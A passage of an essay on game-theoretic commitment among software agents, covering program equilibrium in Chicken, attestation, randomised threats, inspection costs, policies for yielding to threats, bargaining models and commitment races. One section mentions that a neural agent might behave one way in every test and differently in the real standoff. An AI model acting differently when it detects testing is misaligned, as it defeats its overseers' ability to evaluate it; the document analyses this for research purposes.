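The safest rule is to go straight only after proving that the other program swerves, as agent A did in the previous section. But A also yields to any program that it can't understand, so a bluffer can beat it by being unreadable.

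### Code that resists reading

Reading a program's code does not always reveal what it will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Similarly, no program can always determine whether another will swerve. If a perfect checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

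The cloud provider can get round this by stopping any program that is still running at midnight and cancelling its claim. Every program then does something definite within a known time, and a reader with enough time can find out what. But the reader may need more time, or longer proofs, than the program itself. Duclaux and colleagues give an example, which looks like this in Chicken:

```
search for a proof that I go straight
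if there is one:
    swerve
otherwise:
    go straight
```

If the search found a proof that the program goes straight, the program would swerve and the proof would be wrong. A sound system has no such proof, so the program always goes straight. It is fully committed, but a rival can prove this only if its limit on proof length is larger than the program's.

An honest owner can avoid the problem by writing a short program and attaching a proof, but a bluffer doesn't have to do the same. A bluffer might hide the branch that swerves in a million lines of code, or refuse to show the code at all.

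Agents can respond to unreadable code by treating it as evidence of a bluff. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a 1981 result that economists call full unravelling. When people can prove what they know, those with good news prove it, and everyone else assumes the worst about those who stay quiet. In Chicken, committed agents gain from letting others read their code, so an agent that claims to be committed but can't be read is probably bluffing.

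Unravelling can fail if disclosure has drawbacks, or if the reader isn't sure the other side can disclose. Suppose trade secrets prevent 5 of the 10 committed agents from showing their code. Up to 22 flexible agents can then also refuse and still make readers yield, because at least 2 in 11 of those who refuse are committed. If more than 22 flexible agents refuse, readers do better to go straight against everyone who refuses, and so they crash into the 5 committed agents with trade secrets.

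Language models can read code that is too messy for formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of another agent's policy to get around the practical difficulties of program equilibrium. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that the best models scored above 85% on a benchmark of reasoning about game-playing code. In the simple calculation, a reader that caught 85% of bluffs would easily deter bluffing. But if it also misread 15% of real commitments, committing would no longer be worthwhile, because 15% exceeds the limit of 1/11 worked out earlier. A benchmark score may also overstate how well a model would do against code written to fool it.

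### Neural networks

The code that runs a neural network may be short and easy to read, but it reveals almost nothing about what the network will do. That depends on millions or billions of weights, which are numbers set by training, and no single weight corresponds to the decision to swerve. In 2023 DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that the kind of transparency they were studying was out of reach for the systems of the time. In 2026 Duclaux and colleagues still saw a gap between their toy programs and large networks. They expected help from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a network performs.

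For now, a reader can run a copy of the network through thousands of simulated standoffs and count how often it withdraws. But a network could hold on in every test and withdraw in the real standoff. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters such behaviour only if the agent can't tell the real situation from the tests. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) that tests stay informative only if their designers allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. A tester can make the tests more realistic by replaying records of real standoffs, but a more capable network is more likely to notice some remaining difference.

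An owner who wants to prove a commitment can move it outside the network. A short ordinary program could sit between the network and the cloud provider, passing on claims and blocking withdrawals. Because the network could not then cancel a claim, the rival only has to read the short program and check that the network can't bypass it. A network without such a barrier is no easier to read than before, but a firm that says it is committed and hasn't installed one gives its rival a reason to doubt it.

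### Knowing a little about the other program

An agent may know something about its rival, such as which company made it, without knowing exactly how it works. Duclaux and colleagues model this as partial transparency. Each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which they call its caution. Transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes.

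The tests covered only the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome when transparency was 0.47. When transparency was 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the change came at a transparency of 0.14 if the information was about how the programs behave and 0.07 if it was about how their code is written. Programs with a caution of 1 needed full transparency.

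These results assume that a search fails if nobody has been able to determine its outcome. If those searches succeed instead, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

These numbers don't apply directly to Chicken, where programs that defect when unsure, as DUPOC does, cause crashes. A cautious program in Chicken should instead require strong evidence before it goes straight. If the other side is already holding on, the evidence must show at least a 9/11 (about 82%) chance that the other side will give way.

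One of their theorems does hold for every game. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the pure program equilibria have the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the ordinary game. In Chicken, this leaves only the two outcomes where one side wins. Mutual swerving, which the programs in the previous section could sustain by reading each other, is no longer stable, because either side could secretly switch to a program that goes straight.

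### Showing that the code on display is the code that runs

Reading a rival's code helps only if the rival actually runs that code. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, warn that the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. In the purchasing example, the cloud provider runs both programs itself, so the firms only have to trust the provider. Without such a third party, special hardware can provide some of the same assurance.

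A trusted execution environment is a protected region of a processor that isolates a program even from the operating system. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the processor computes a hash of the program's initial code and settings, which is a short fingerprint that changes if either of them changes. The processor then signs a report containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The report also includes a number that the reader has just chosen, so the owner can't reuse an old report. How much this procedure, called remote attestation, proves depends on the quality of the hardware, whether the list of approved hashes is up to date, and whether the reader trusts the manufacturer.

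A firm might instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could prove that its secret code never withdraws a claim. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that such a proof covers a fixed piece of code and doesn't show that the live agent is running it. Attestation does identify the running code, but only by its hash, which means nothing to a reader who has never seen the code.

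An independent auditor can fill the gap by reading the secret code and publishing a verdict with the code's hash. If the attested hash matches the published one, the rival knows that the audited code is running. The 5 committed agents with trade secrets could then also prove their commitment without showing a rival their code. An audit takes far fewer resources than proving everything with zero-knowledge proofs, which *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes as prohibitive.

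If the agent consults a language model on another machine, the rival may also need to know which model produced the answer. *AI Identity* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from attesting the code, with its own methods.

The hash covers the program as it was at launch, so it stays the same if the program later accepts new instructions from its owner. An auditor therefore has to check that the code accepts no such instructions and that the owner has no other way to cancel the claim.

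### Hidden randomness

Even a reader who knows exactly what code is running can't be sure what it will do if it makes a random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) compares readers who can predict the actual choice with readers who can learn only the odds.

In one example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot is honest, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000, but it might steal the whole sum. Alice can pay $2,000 to inspect it first. If inspection reveals only the probability that the robot will be honest, Alice will lend after inspecting as long as that probability is at least five in six. Bob therefore makes the robot only slightly more honest than that, instead of always honest. Alice's average gain from lending is then less than the $2,000 inspection fee, so she stops inspecting. Bob could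 then submit a robot that always steals, so she doesn't lend either.

The same thing can happen in Chicken, as a form of brinkmanship. Suppose a program waits until the last moment, then goes straight with probability 20% and otherwise swerves. That is above the critical risk of 2/11 (about 18%), so an agent that reads the code should still swerve, even though it knows the exact odds. Inspection stops an agent from exaggerating its resolve, but an agent that can randomise needs very little resolve to make the other swerve.

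One remedy is to have the cloud provider draw the random number and show it to both agents before they choose. The reader can then work out what the program will do, and go straight whenever the program will swerve. This works only if both sides trust the provider's draw and the program can't use a random number of its own.

Alice's other remedy is to trust Bob partially. If she has a safer option that earns each of them $10,000 when the robot is honest and limits her loss to $25,000 when it steals, Bob has to make the robot honest about 88% of the time to get her full trust. Inspection can then be worth paying for. A driver in the standard Chicken payoff table has no middle option.

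### The price of looking

Inspection also takes time and money. Suppose that inspecting a claim reveals for certain whether it is a bluff, but lowers the reader's payoff by c. A reader who yields without inspecting gets −1. If the claim is a bluff, inspecting raises this to +1 before subtracting c, a gain of 2, so when c is 0.1, inspection is worthwhile only if more than 5% of claims are bluffs. If nobody bluffed, readers would have no reason to inspect, and bluffing would then become profitable. In equilibrium, 5% of claims are bluffs and readers inspect half of all claims.

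If the cost of inspection falls to a tenth, only 0.5% of claims are bluffs, but readers still inspect half of all claims, because at that rate a bluff is worth 0. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) prove that a similar pattern holds in general. Apart from a limited number of sudden jumps, changing the cost of simulating an opponent doesn't change how often the simulator simulates, only how the opponent behaves.

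Costly inspection can still help both sides a lot. In one example, a company offers Alice an AI assistant to manage her $100,000. If the assistant is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000, but it could steal everything. Without inspection, she refuses the offer. If she can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant, there is an equilibrium where it steals 7% of the time. Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

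Kovařík and colleagues noted in 2024 that a robot's owner might deliberately make it harder to analyse, or might simplify it and even subsidise the analysis. But an inspector who receives a subsidy is tempted to do a careless job and keep the money.

The two sides could also share a simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies agents that together watch a simulation of their own interaction, in which the simulated agents watch another simulation, and so on. This setup is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with later rounds counting for less. Repeated games can have equilibria that are worse than any in the single game, so joint simulation could in theory do harm, though people would probably agree to it only if they expected to benefit.

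In Chicken, subsidizing inspection can hurt the player who inspects. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) consider a subsidy large enough that the simulator always simulates the other player and then plays its best response. The other player can therefore submit a program that goes straight, knowing that the simulator will swerve. This eliminates both the equilibrium in which the simulator wins and the mixed equilibrium.

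They say that this may be good or bad for the simulator, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached, because in games of this kind both players generally do worse in the mixed equilibrium than in either pure one. That isn't true of the standard table, where each driver gets −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium and the driver who yields in a pure one gets −1. A driver who always looks gets −1, and without looking would have got +1, −0.1 or −1. The subsidy therefore makes up for a worse result only if it is worth more than the driver loses by yielding.

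## Deciding whether to yield to a real commitment

Suppose an agent has read its rival's code, confirmed that the rival is actually running it, and found that the rival will certainly go straight. The agent's payoff is now -1 if it swerves and -10 if it goes straight. It should swerve if it will never face another standoff and nobody has tried to predict its choice. But the rival may have committed only because it expected the agent to swerve, and other rivals may soon reason the same way. The designer therefore has to choose a policy for all such standoffs before any of them begins.

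The agent could yield to a real commitment always, never, or with some fixed probability. We assume that two flexible agents both swerve and get 0, so a rival gains by committing only if its average payoff is then above 0.

### Always yielding

An agent that always yields never crashes. But a rival that reads this policy gets +1 by committing and 0 by staying flexible, so every such rival commits and the agent gets −1 every time. The rivals hardly need a commitment device, since they can just go straight.

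Self-driving cars could end up in this position. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to analyse how they would interact with pedestrians. In his summary for Planetizen, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he points out that pedestrians usually give way to cars today, even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is neither, and it obeys the law, so people can step out in front of it without fear as long as it has room to brake. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reached a similar conclusion from a model in which pedestrians hesitate in front of a human driver, who may not stop, but cross more boldly in front of a self-driving car.

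Human drivers benefit from being unreliable. If being hit is 100,000 times as bad for a pedestrian as crossing first is good, a driver who fails to stop once in 100,000 times gives the pedestrian enough reason to wait. This is an unintended "threat that leaves something to chance."

Engineers call the opposite case the freezing robot problem, where a vehicle that yields to everybody makes little or no progress. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models a self-driving car and another road user who meet at a crossing without signs. In this model, called Sequential Chicken, both sides choose at every step whether to go slow or fast. If each can signal its intentions only by its position, the best strategy for both is to become more likely to yield as they get closer, but never certain to, so some chance of a collision remains.

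Some evidence suggests that pedestrians learn to exploit cautious vehicles. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, cite a 2019 video analysis of automated transport systems for the claim that people quickly discover they can push in front of a vehicle that always stops. They also ran an experiment in which 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a real self-driving car that followed the Sequential Chicken model. For safety, the car's top speed was 0.2 metres a second, participants had to step on every floor tile so that they walked at a matching slow pace, and a passenger could cut the motors at any time.

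The participants became more likely to yield as the car got closer, much as the model predicts, but in the last metre they yielded more often than predicted. The best fit implied that they considered a collision only as bad as a three-second delay. Soni and Fox suggest that the participants trusted the passenger to stop the car, or mostly wanted to avoid an uncomfortably close pass.

Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, but this figure means little, because the experimenter started the car closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss. The experiment also had no comparison car that always stopped, so it can't show how much difference the threat of not stopping made. The three emergency stops may be more revealing. The participants involved said that they had been deliberately testing the passenger, who was the part of the system that always yielded, and that they would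 have been less aggressive with no passenger in the car.

This doesn't mean that a car should be willing to hit people. Yielding delays the car by a few seconds and benefits the pedestrian, and a city may well prefer this to any deliberate risk of injury. Soni and Fox also think a car could replace the risk of a collision with a milder penalty, such as coming close enough to make a pedestrian uncomfortable. A purchasing agent has less reason to always yield, because its rivals would then take every block of processors.

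### Never yielding

An agent that never yields to commitments goes straight if its rival has committed to going straight, and swerves if the rival is flexible. A rival that knows this gets −10 by committing and 0 by staying flexible, so it stays flexible. If every rival knows the policy, the agent never crashes and gets 0 every time.

If a rival commits anyway, going straight gives the agent a payoff 9 lower than swerving would, so the policy fails Selten's test for believable threats. Causal decision theory, which recommends whichever action will have the best effects from now on, also favors swerving. A rival that expects the agent to follow this theory will commit.

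Refusing to yield can also be rational under two other theories of rational choice. An agent using updateless decision theory follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in, even after it finds out that its rival has committed. Before any rival commits, refusing looks better than yielding if rivals will predict the agent's response, because they won't commit if they expect it to refuse.

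Functional decision theory, which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, treats a choice as the output of a procedure. It recommends the output that would be best, given that anyone who accurately predicts the agent is computing the same procedure. A rival who predicts accurately will have committed if the output is "swerve" and stayed flexible if it is "go straight". So the agent shouldn't treat the rival's commitment as independent of its own choice.

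Many philosophers are unconvinced. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's published referee report on the functional decision theory paper, explains why the theory struggles to gain acceptance in academic philosophy and why the referee thinks it is wrong. But a designer can write a refusal to yield into an agent's code whichever theory is correct. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that an agent that follows causal decision theory can also bind itself in advance to a policy it would later regret.

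A more practical objection is that some rivals will have committed without knowing the policy, perhaps because they wrote their programs before the agent published it or because they misread it. Let g be the share of rivals that will commit regardless of the policy, and suppose the others read it and commit only if they gain by it. The agent then averages −10g if it never yields and −1 if it always yields, so never yielding is better only if g is below 10%.

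### Yielding most of the time

An agent can discourage commitments without always refusing to yield. Yudkowsky explains how in his online story *planecrash*, where children divide 12 sweets by playing what economists call the ultimatum game. One child proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If a child thinks that 6 each is fair but is offered only 5, the child should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer would keep 7 if the child accepts, so a greedy offer earns the proposer slightly less than 6 on average, which is less than a fair offer would. Most greedy offers are still accepted, so few sweets are wasted.

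Mikhail Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, applies the same rule to threats and to Chicken. In his example, the payoffs are 5 for winning, −1 for yielding and −100 for each side in a crash. He takes 2 as the fair payoff because each side would average that if a coin toss decided who yields. The agent should yield to a committed rival 97% of the time, which gives the rival an average of 1.85.

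For the standard table, let y be the probability that the agent yields. A committed rival gets:

(1 × y) + (−10 × (1 − y)) = 11y − 10

This is 0 when y is 10/11, or about 91%. If the agent yields less often than that, a rival that knows the policy does better to stay flexible. Against a rival that commits anyway, the agent gets:

(−1 × y) + (−10 × (1 − y)) = 9y − 10

At y = 10/11 the agent averages −20/11, or about −1.8. In practice it should leave a small margin by yielding slightly less often. If it yields 90% of the time, the rival averages −0.1 and the agent −1.9.

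The agent's payoffs under the three policies are:

| Policy | Rival reads the policy first | Rival commits regardless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always yield** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Never yield** | 0 | −10 | −10g |
| **Yield just under 10 times in 11** | 0 | −1.8 | −1.8g |

Yielding just under 10 times in 11 is better than always yielding as long as g is below 55%, and better than never yielding if any rivals commit regardless. At g = 5%, an agent that does this loses about 0.09 on average, compared with 0.5 if it never yields.

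A worse crash makes little difference to this result, because the agent needs to risk it less often. If the crash payoff is −1,000, the agent can yield 1,000 times in 1,001 and still leave the rival with no profit from committing. Against a rival that commits anyway, the agent then expects about −2, compared with −1,000 if it never yielded.

One commenter on Samin's post suggested a simpler rule for the ultimatum game, which is to accept with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes an even split the proposer's best offer. But it accepts $4 out of $10 only 40% of the time, compared with 83% under Yudkowsky's rule, so both players end up with nothing much more often.

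How often the agent should yield depends on the rival's payoffs, which the agent may not know. If winning is worth 5 to the rival, the agent has to yield less than two-thirds of the time to deter it, and expects about −4 if the rival commits anyway. A rival also has a reason to exaggerate how much a crash would hurt it, which is the reverse of an ordinary bluff. If it convinces the agent that its crash payoff is −1,000 when it is really −10, the agent will nearly always yield and the rival will average 0.99 by committing. Samin recommends never giving in to a threat from someone whose payoffs are completely unknown. On the standard table, an agent that follows this advice will lose heavily if many such rivals have committed regardless.

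### Rivals that committed before they knew

DiGiovanni objects that a policy can't influence commitments made before it is published. Suppose a rival firm locks in its program on Monday because it expects other agents to yield. On Tuesday our agent publishes its policy of yielding only 90% of the time. The firm's commitment is now a mistake, but it was reasonable given what the firm believed on Monday, and the firm can't take it back.

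DiGiovanni argues that a policy of rejecting unfair demands solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it, or if rivals choose their own policies in response to it. He finds neither plausible. An agent with this policy refuses to let it depend on what its rival does, because it doesn't want to be exploited. A rival can reason the same way and make an unconditional demand because it expects most agents to give in. He says that two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are back in ordinary simultaneous Chicken, where each will go straight if it is confident enough that the other will swerve.

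More intelligence won't necessarily help. DiGiovanni distinguishes problems that nature poses from problems that other agents pose, which may get harder as those agents get more intelligent. Two agents could also accept the same decision theory and still bargain differently because they have different evidence or have met different opponents.

Samin thinks it shouldn't matter who committed first. If an agent responds the same way no matter when it learns of a commitment, a rival gains nothing by committing sooner, and a rival that commits anyway does slightly worse than if it had cooperated. His policy also gives in most of the time, so an occasional mistake by a rival does limited damage.

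A commenter on Samin's post replied that the two sides are in the same position. The target wants a fixed policy of refusing so that nobody will threaten it, and the threatener wants a fixed policy of threatening so that targets will give in. Cooperation among targets, for instance, might break this symmetry in their favour, but other factors could favour the threateners. The commenter wasn't convinced that the case for the targets is strong enough to make work on preventing threats unnecessary.

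The standard table supports the critics on one point. The policy that sacrifices the least of its owner's payoff also does the least to discourage rivals that commit without reading it. Suppose rivals know only how often agents yield on average. If nine agents in ten yield 90% of the time and the tenth always yields, the average is 91%, which is above 10/11, so rivals still gain by committing. If instead some agents never yield and the rest always do, rivals stop committing once more than 1 agent in 11 never yields.

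The objection defeats the stronger claim that capable agents will have no reason to make threats or enter commitment races, but not the advice that a single agent yield with a set probability. That policy still does better than always yielding unless more than half of the agent's rivals would commit regardless. DiGiovanni himself expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, but he doesn't think these arguments justify being confident about it.

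### Telling a threat from a fair demand

An agent that refuses one demand in ten needs to know which demands this policy covers. A commenter on Samin's post noted that ignoring "Pay your mortgage or we will repossess your house" would end badly, even though it sounds like a threat. The lender would rather repossess the house than let the borrower live there for free, so this is a warning, like the householder's to the trespasser. Samin agrees that it isn't a threat, provided that nobody has altered the lender's preferences to make a threat look like a warning.

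An agent can ask whether the other side would do the same thing if it had no hope of influencing anyone. If so, refusing to yield won't discourage the other side. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly observes that giving in to extortion encourages other people to extort you, while successful bargaining doesn't encourage them to harm you.

This test is harder to apply to a rival that can't change its behaviour. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that happens to be rolling down a hill. But if drivers swerve for all boulders, an opponent will make itself look like one, or will send somebody with no authority to negotiate. One commenter gave the example of customer service staff whose job is to send people away empty-handed and never pass a complaint upwards. Samin says an agent should swerve for natural boulders but not for those that somebody created to make it swerve.

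Reading the rival's code doesn't show why the rival can't back down. Two purchasing scripts could be identical, with no instruction for withdrawing a claim, although one programmer left it out ten years ago because there were no rivals and the other deleted it last week to win. The agent has to look at when the owner wrote the script, who chose to use it tonight, and whether the owner had a better program available. Even if an old script wasn't written to make others yield, firms may start using it for that purpose once they notice that it works.

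A commitment to go straight can also be fair. If two firms agree to take turns and the first had the processors last night, the second may bind itself to hold on tonight because it doubts that the first will keep its word. Refusing to yield one time in ten would punish the second firm for following the agreement.

Firms that disagree about what is fair can crash even if neither wants to exploit the other. Suppose one firm thinks each should win half the nights. The other has stricter deadlines and sincerely believes it deserves three nights in four, so it binds itself to go straight on three nights and swerve on the fourth. If the first firm yielded whenever its rival went straight, the rival would gain 2 units every four nights. To reduce that gain to 0, which it considers fair, the first firm has to refuse to yield on 2 in 33 of the nights when its rival goes straight. They then crash about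 once every 22 nights. If the first firm also thought it deserved three nights in four, it would refuse twice as often, and they would crash about once every 11 nights.

An agent could revise its idea of fairness after each crash, but then a stubborn rival could train it to accept less. Samin opposes any revision when the agent faces strangers with very different values, especially revision towards an unequal split. A commenter worried that in complicated real disputes, which allow many ideas of fairness, refusing to revise could be almost as destructive as never giving in.

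DiGiovanni discusses an earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's, in which each side makes a series of offers that are steadily worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side too, until they meet. This avoids a fight without rewarding greed. But a rival that expects to win anyway may refuse to take part, because it fears that the other side will demand more once a fight is no longer possible. (*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026) looks for changes that help both sides even if they never agree on what is fair.)

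### What to ask of an agent's policy

An assessor should first find out which rivals can read the policy before committing themselves. If none can, a single agent gains nothing by refusing and should always yield. In the purchasing example, the firms hand over their code at eleven o'clock, so a firm that wants its policy to deter rivals has to publish it well before then.

The assessor then needs to check how often the agent yields by testing it against an opponent that is certain to go straight. An agent that yields 10 times in 11 has a 39% chance of yielding in all of the first ten trials, which would make it look as though it always yields. The assessor needs 32 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. Rivals that judge the agent by its record face the same problem, and may commit against it simply because they haven't yet seen it refuse.

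It also matters when the agent draws its random number. If a rival can see the number first, it will commit only when the agent is about to yield. If the rival can still back out after the draw, it can try committing every time, win 10 times in 11 and withdraw the other time. A commenter on Samin's post showed that bargaining has the same weakness. Someone who first asks for $9 out of $10, and falls back on an even split if refused, ends up with about $7 on average. Samin would reject all such opening offers, explain the policy, and apply it only to a final offer. A purchasing agent should likewise draw its number only after checking that the rival's commitment is irreversible.

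The assessor can test how the agent recognises threats by giving it pairs of cases in which the other side makes the same demand for different reasons. For example, one landlord may have another tenant waiting, while another would rather leave the home empty than be seen to back down. An agent that treats both alike will either refuse ordinary business terms or give in to extortion.

Finally, the assessor should ask the owner whether they would step in when the draw comes up "go straight". The owner will be tempted to, because the agent will be about to cause a crash that it could still avoid. If the owner would step in, the agent in effect always yields, and a rival that knows the owner well enough to expect this will commit.

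## When both sides are committed

An agent that finds its rival committed to going straight can still swerve. If both are committed, neither can swerve, and each gets −10. This can happen to careful agents as well as reckless ones. They may commit at the same moment, hurry to commit before they know enough about each other, or take too long to check each other's commitments. Their programs may fail to recognise each other, or each may wrongly expect the other to give way.

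### Why bargainers make extreme demands

In the standard table an agent can only swerve or go straight, but many disputes allow a compromise. Each purchasing agent could commit to taking half of the block of processors, and the two commitments would be compatible. Economists have modeled this kind of commitment since the 1980s, and in the simplest models the option to compromise is not enough for careful agents to avoid the crash.

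*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) was the first formal model of Schelling's account of commitment. Two bargainers simultaneously demand shares of a fixed sum, and each learns only afterwards, and privately, what it would cost to back down. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) analyzes a version in which backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole sum. Let q be each side's chance of facing the high cost and being stuck with its demand. For every q, there is an equilibrium in which, with probability q², both sides are stuck with incompatible demands and get nothing. If q is below 1/2, every equilibrium carries some risk of this outcome.

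The reason is easiest to see if both costs become public before anyone has to back down, a case for which Dutta finds the same result. Suppose q is 30% and both sides plan to ask for half, but one considers asking for nearly everything. There is a 21% chance that it will be stuck while the other is free, in which case it gets nearly everything, and a 9% chance that both will be stuck and get nothing. The other 70% of the time it is free and can take the half that the other side left for it. On average it gets about 56% of the sum, which is more than half, so the two sides would not keep to a plan of asking for half each.

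In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) let each side either stay flexible or pay a small fee to commit to a demand. A flexible side accepts whatever a committed side leaves. If both sides commit to incompatible demands, both get nothing. Ellingsen and Miettinen predict the outcome by eliminating every choice that does worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, then repeating this with the remaining choices.

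This leaves very little, and Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, explains why in two steps. Suppose the sum is 100, the fee is 1, and two flexible sides split the sum equally. Committing to 50 or less is pointless, because a flexible bargainer gets at least as much and saves the fee. So every commitment is to more than 50, and any two of them clash because they add up to more than 100. A commitment to 60 is then just as likely to end in conflict as a commitment to 100.

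The second step compares a commitment to 60 with a gamble:

| | Other side flexible | Other side committed |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit to 60** | 59 | −1 |
| **Commit to 100 with probability 60%, otherwise stay flexible** | 79.4 | −0.6 at worst |

The gamble is better in both columns, and a similar gamble beats every other demand between 50 and 100. So the only sensible choices left are to demand everything or to stay flexible.

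These two choices form a game of Chicken. A side gets 99 if it alone commits, 50 if both are flexible, 0 if it alone is flexible, and −1 if both commit. The game has two equilibria in which one side takes everything, and a mixed equilibrium in which each side commits 98% of the time and they clash in 96% of games. They clash so often because yielding to a demand for everything gets a bargainer 0, which is hardly better than the −1 from a clash. In the standard table, where crashing is 9 units worse than yielding, the drivers crash in only 1% of games.

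Attempts to commit can also fail. Ellingsen and Miettinen find that if each attempt succeeds with probability q below 1, only one outcome remains, in which both sides try to commit to getting everything and clash with probability q². At q = 90%, they clash 81% of the time. A side that stayed flexible against such a rival would average only 5, because it would get its half only when the rival's attempt failed. If it also tried to commit, it would average 8.5 after the fee. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* points out that this result assumes both sides can attempt to commit only before negotiations begin.

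A worse crash changes the conclusion. On the standard table, suppose both agents try to commit and each attempt binds with probability q. An agent whose attempt fails stays flexible. Each agent then averages −10q², while one that made no attempt would average −q, so both should try only if q is below 1/10. At q = 5%, they crash once in 400 games. Both sides may therefore be tempted to use a device that rarely works, though it does little damage. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur finds a similar result for bargaining over shares. As both sides' power to commit shrinks to nothing, every equilibrium outcome approaches a standard formula for compromise.

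### When moderation pays

Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that an attempt to commit is equally likely to succeed whatever the two sides demand. Dutta drops this assumption. In his model, a bargainer sees the cost of backing down and then decides whether to do it. An extreme demand can therefore fail because it leaves the opponent too little to gain from conceding. The cost can take any value within a range, and both sides observe it almost exactly. In equilibrium, they never make incompatible demands if they face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough.

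*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) makes the cost of backing down depend on how much a side concedes, so a larger demand can make the other side unwilling to back down. Suppose each unit conceded costs 1, and a firm has asked for 70 out of 100. If its rival asks for 60, the firm can accept the remaining 40, which is 30 less than it asked for. That leaves it with 40 − 30 = 10, which is better than no deal. If the rival asks for 70, accepting would leave the firm with 30 − 40 = −10, so it prefers to hold on.

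Whether a smaller demand helps depends on whether the other side can still reconsider after committing. A firm that would only be embarrassed to back down can do so, and is more likely to if less is demanded of it. A program with no instruction for withdrawing its claim cannot back down, so a smaller demand helps only if it is compatible with the program's own.

Groups of more than two can sometimes escape the problem. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2025) models a group in which each member can declare the smallest share it will vote for, and the declaration becomes binding with a fixed probability. The results suggest that unanimity is the only voting rule that causes wasteful delay. Even a rule that lets the group overrule just one member avoids it, presumably because the group can then leave out whoever demands the most. Two rivals don't have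 that option, because each always needs the other's agreement. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, found that efficient equilibria do exist under unanimity, but only if commitments are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough.

### How precedents can restore fair demands

Pei studies two sides that bargain repeatedly. In his model, if both are flexible, they divide the sum as they did the last time they avoided a clash. An agent that gives way tonight therefore loses tonight's processors and also sets a bad precedent for tomorrow. Pei proves that when the players are patient and committing lowers their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period.

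Suppose the precedent is an equal split and the rival will probably commit to half. A flexible agent would probably get the other half without paying the fee to commit. An agent pays the fee anyway to protect itself against the small chance that the rival will demand everything. If that happened, a flexible agent would lose both the night's processors and the precedent. An agent committed to half would clash with the rival and lose the night's processors, but it would keep the equal precedent.

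The rival also has little reason to demand everything, because that works only if the agent is flexible that night, and otherwise the rival wastes a night. Each side remains willing to commit to half only if both occasionally stay flexible and, even more rarely, demand everything.

Suppose the fee is 1% of a night's processors, tomorrow counts 99% as much as today, and each agent values processors in proportion to the number it gets. Under Pei's equations, each agent then commits to half on about 99% of nights, stays flexible on about 1%, and demands everything on about 0.02%. The agents clash about once in 2,500 nights. With the same fee and no precedents, they would clash on 96% of nights in the mixed equilibrium.

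Precedents make this outcome possible but don't guarantee it, since the same game also has wasteful equilibria. In Pei's equilibria, once one side has taken everything, it can expect to keep nearly everything from then on, so an agent that happens to be flexible on the night the other side first does this could lose the processors more or less permanently. Precedents also can't help agents that will meet only once.

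### Commitment races

The bargainers in these models happen to commit at the same time. A commitment race is a contest to bind oneself before learning what the other side has done, and it gives agents a reason to commit too early. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo applied the idea in 2019 to what he called consequentialists. These are agents that choose only by the results they expect and don't care whether somebody created their situation in order to exploit them. He argued roughly as follows:

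1. A consequentialist gives in to a credible threat whenever giving in costs less than resisting, unless it has enough of a reputation to protect.
2. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in and not retaliate.
3. When two consequentialists meet, the one that commits first can therefore control what the other does. In Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.
4. Each therefore wants to commit as soon as possible, even though it would choose a better commitment if it first learned more.
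5. Two agents that commit in ignorance of each other may lock in an outcome that is disastrous for both.

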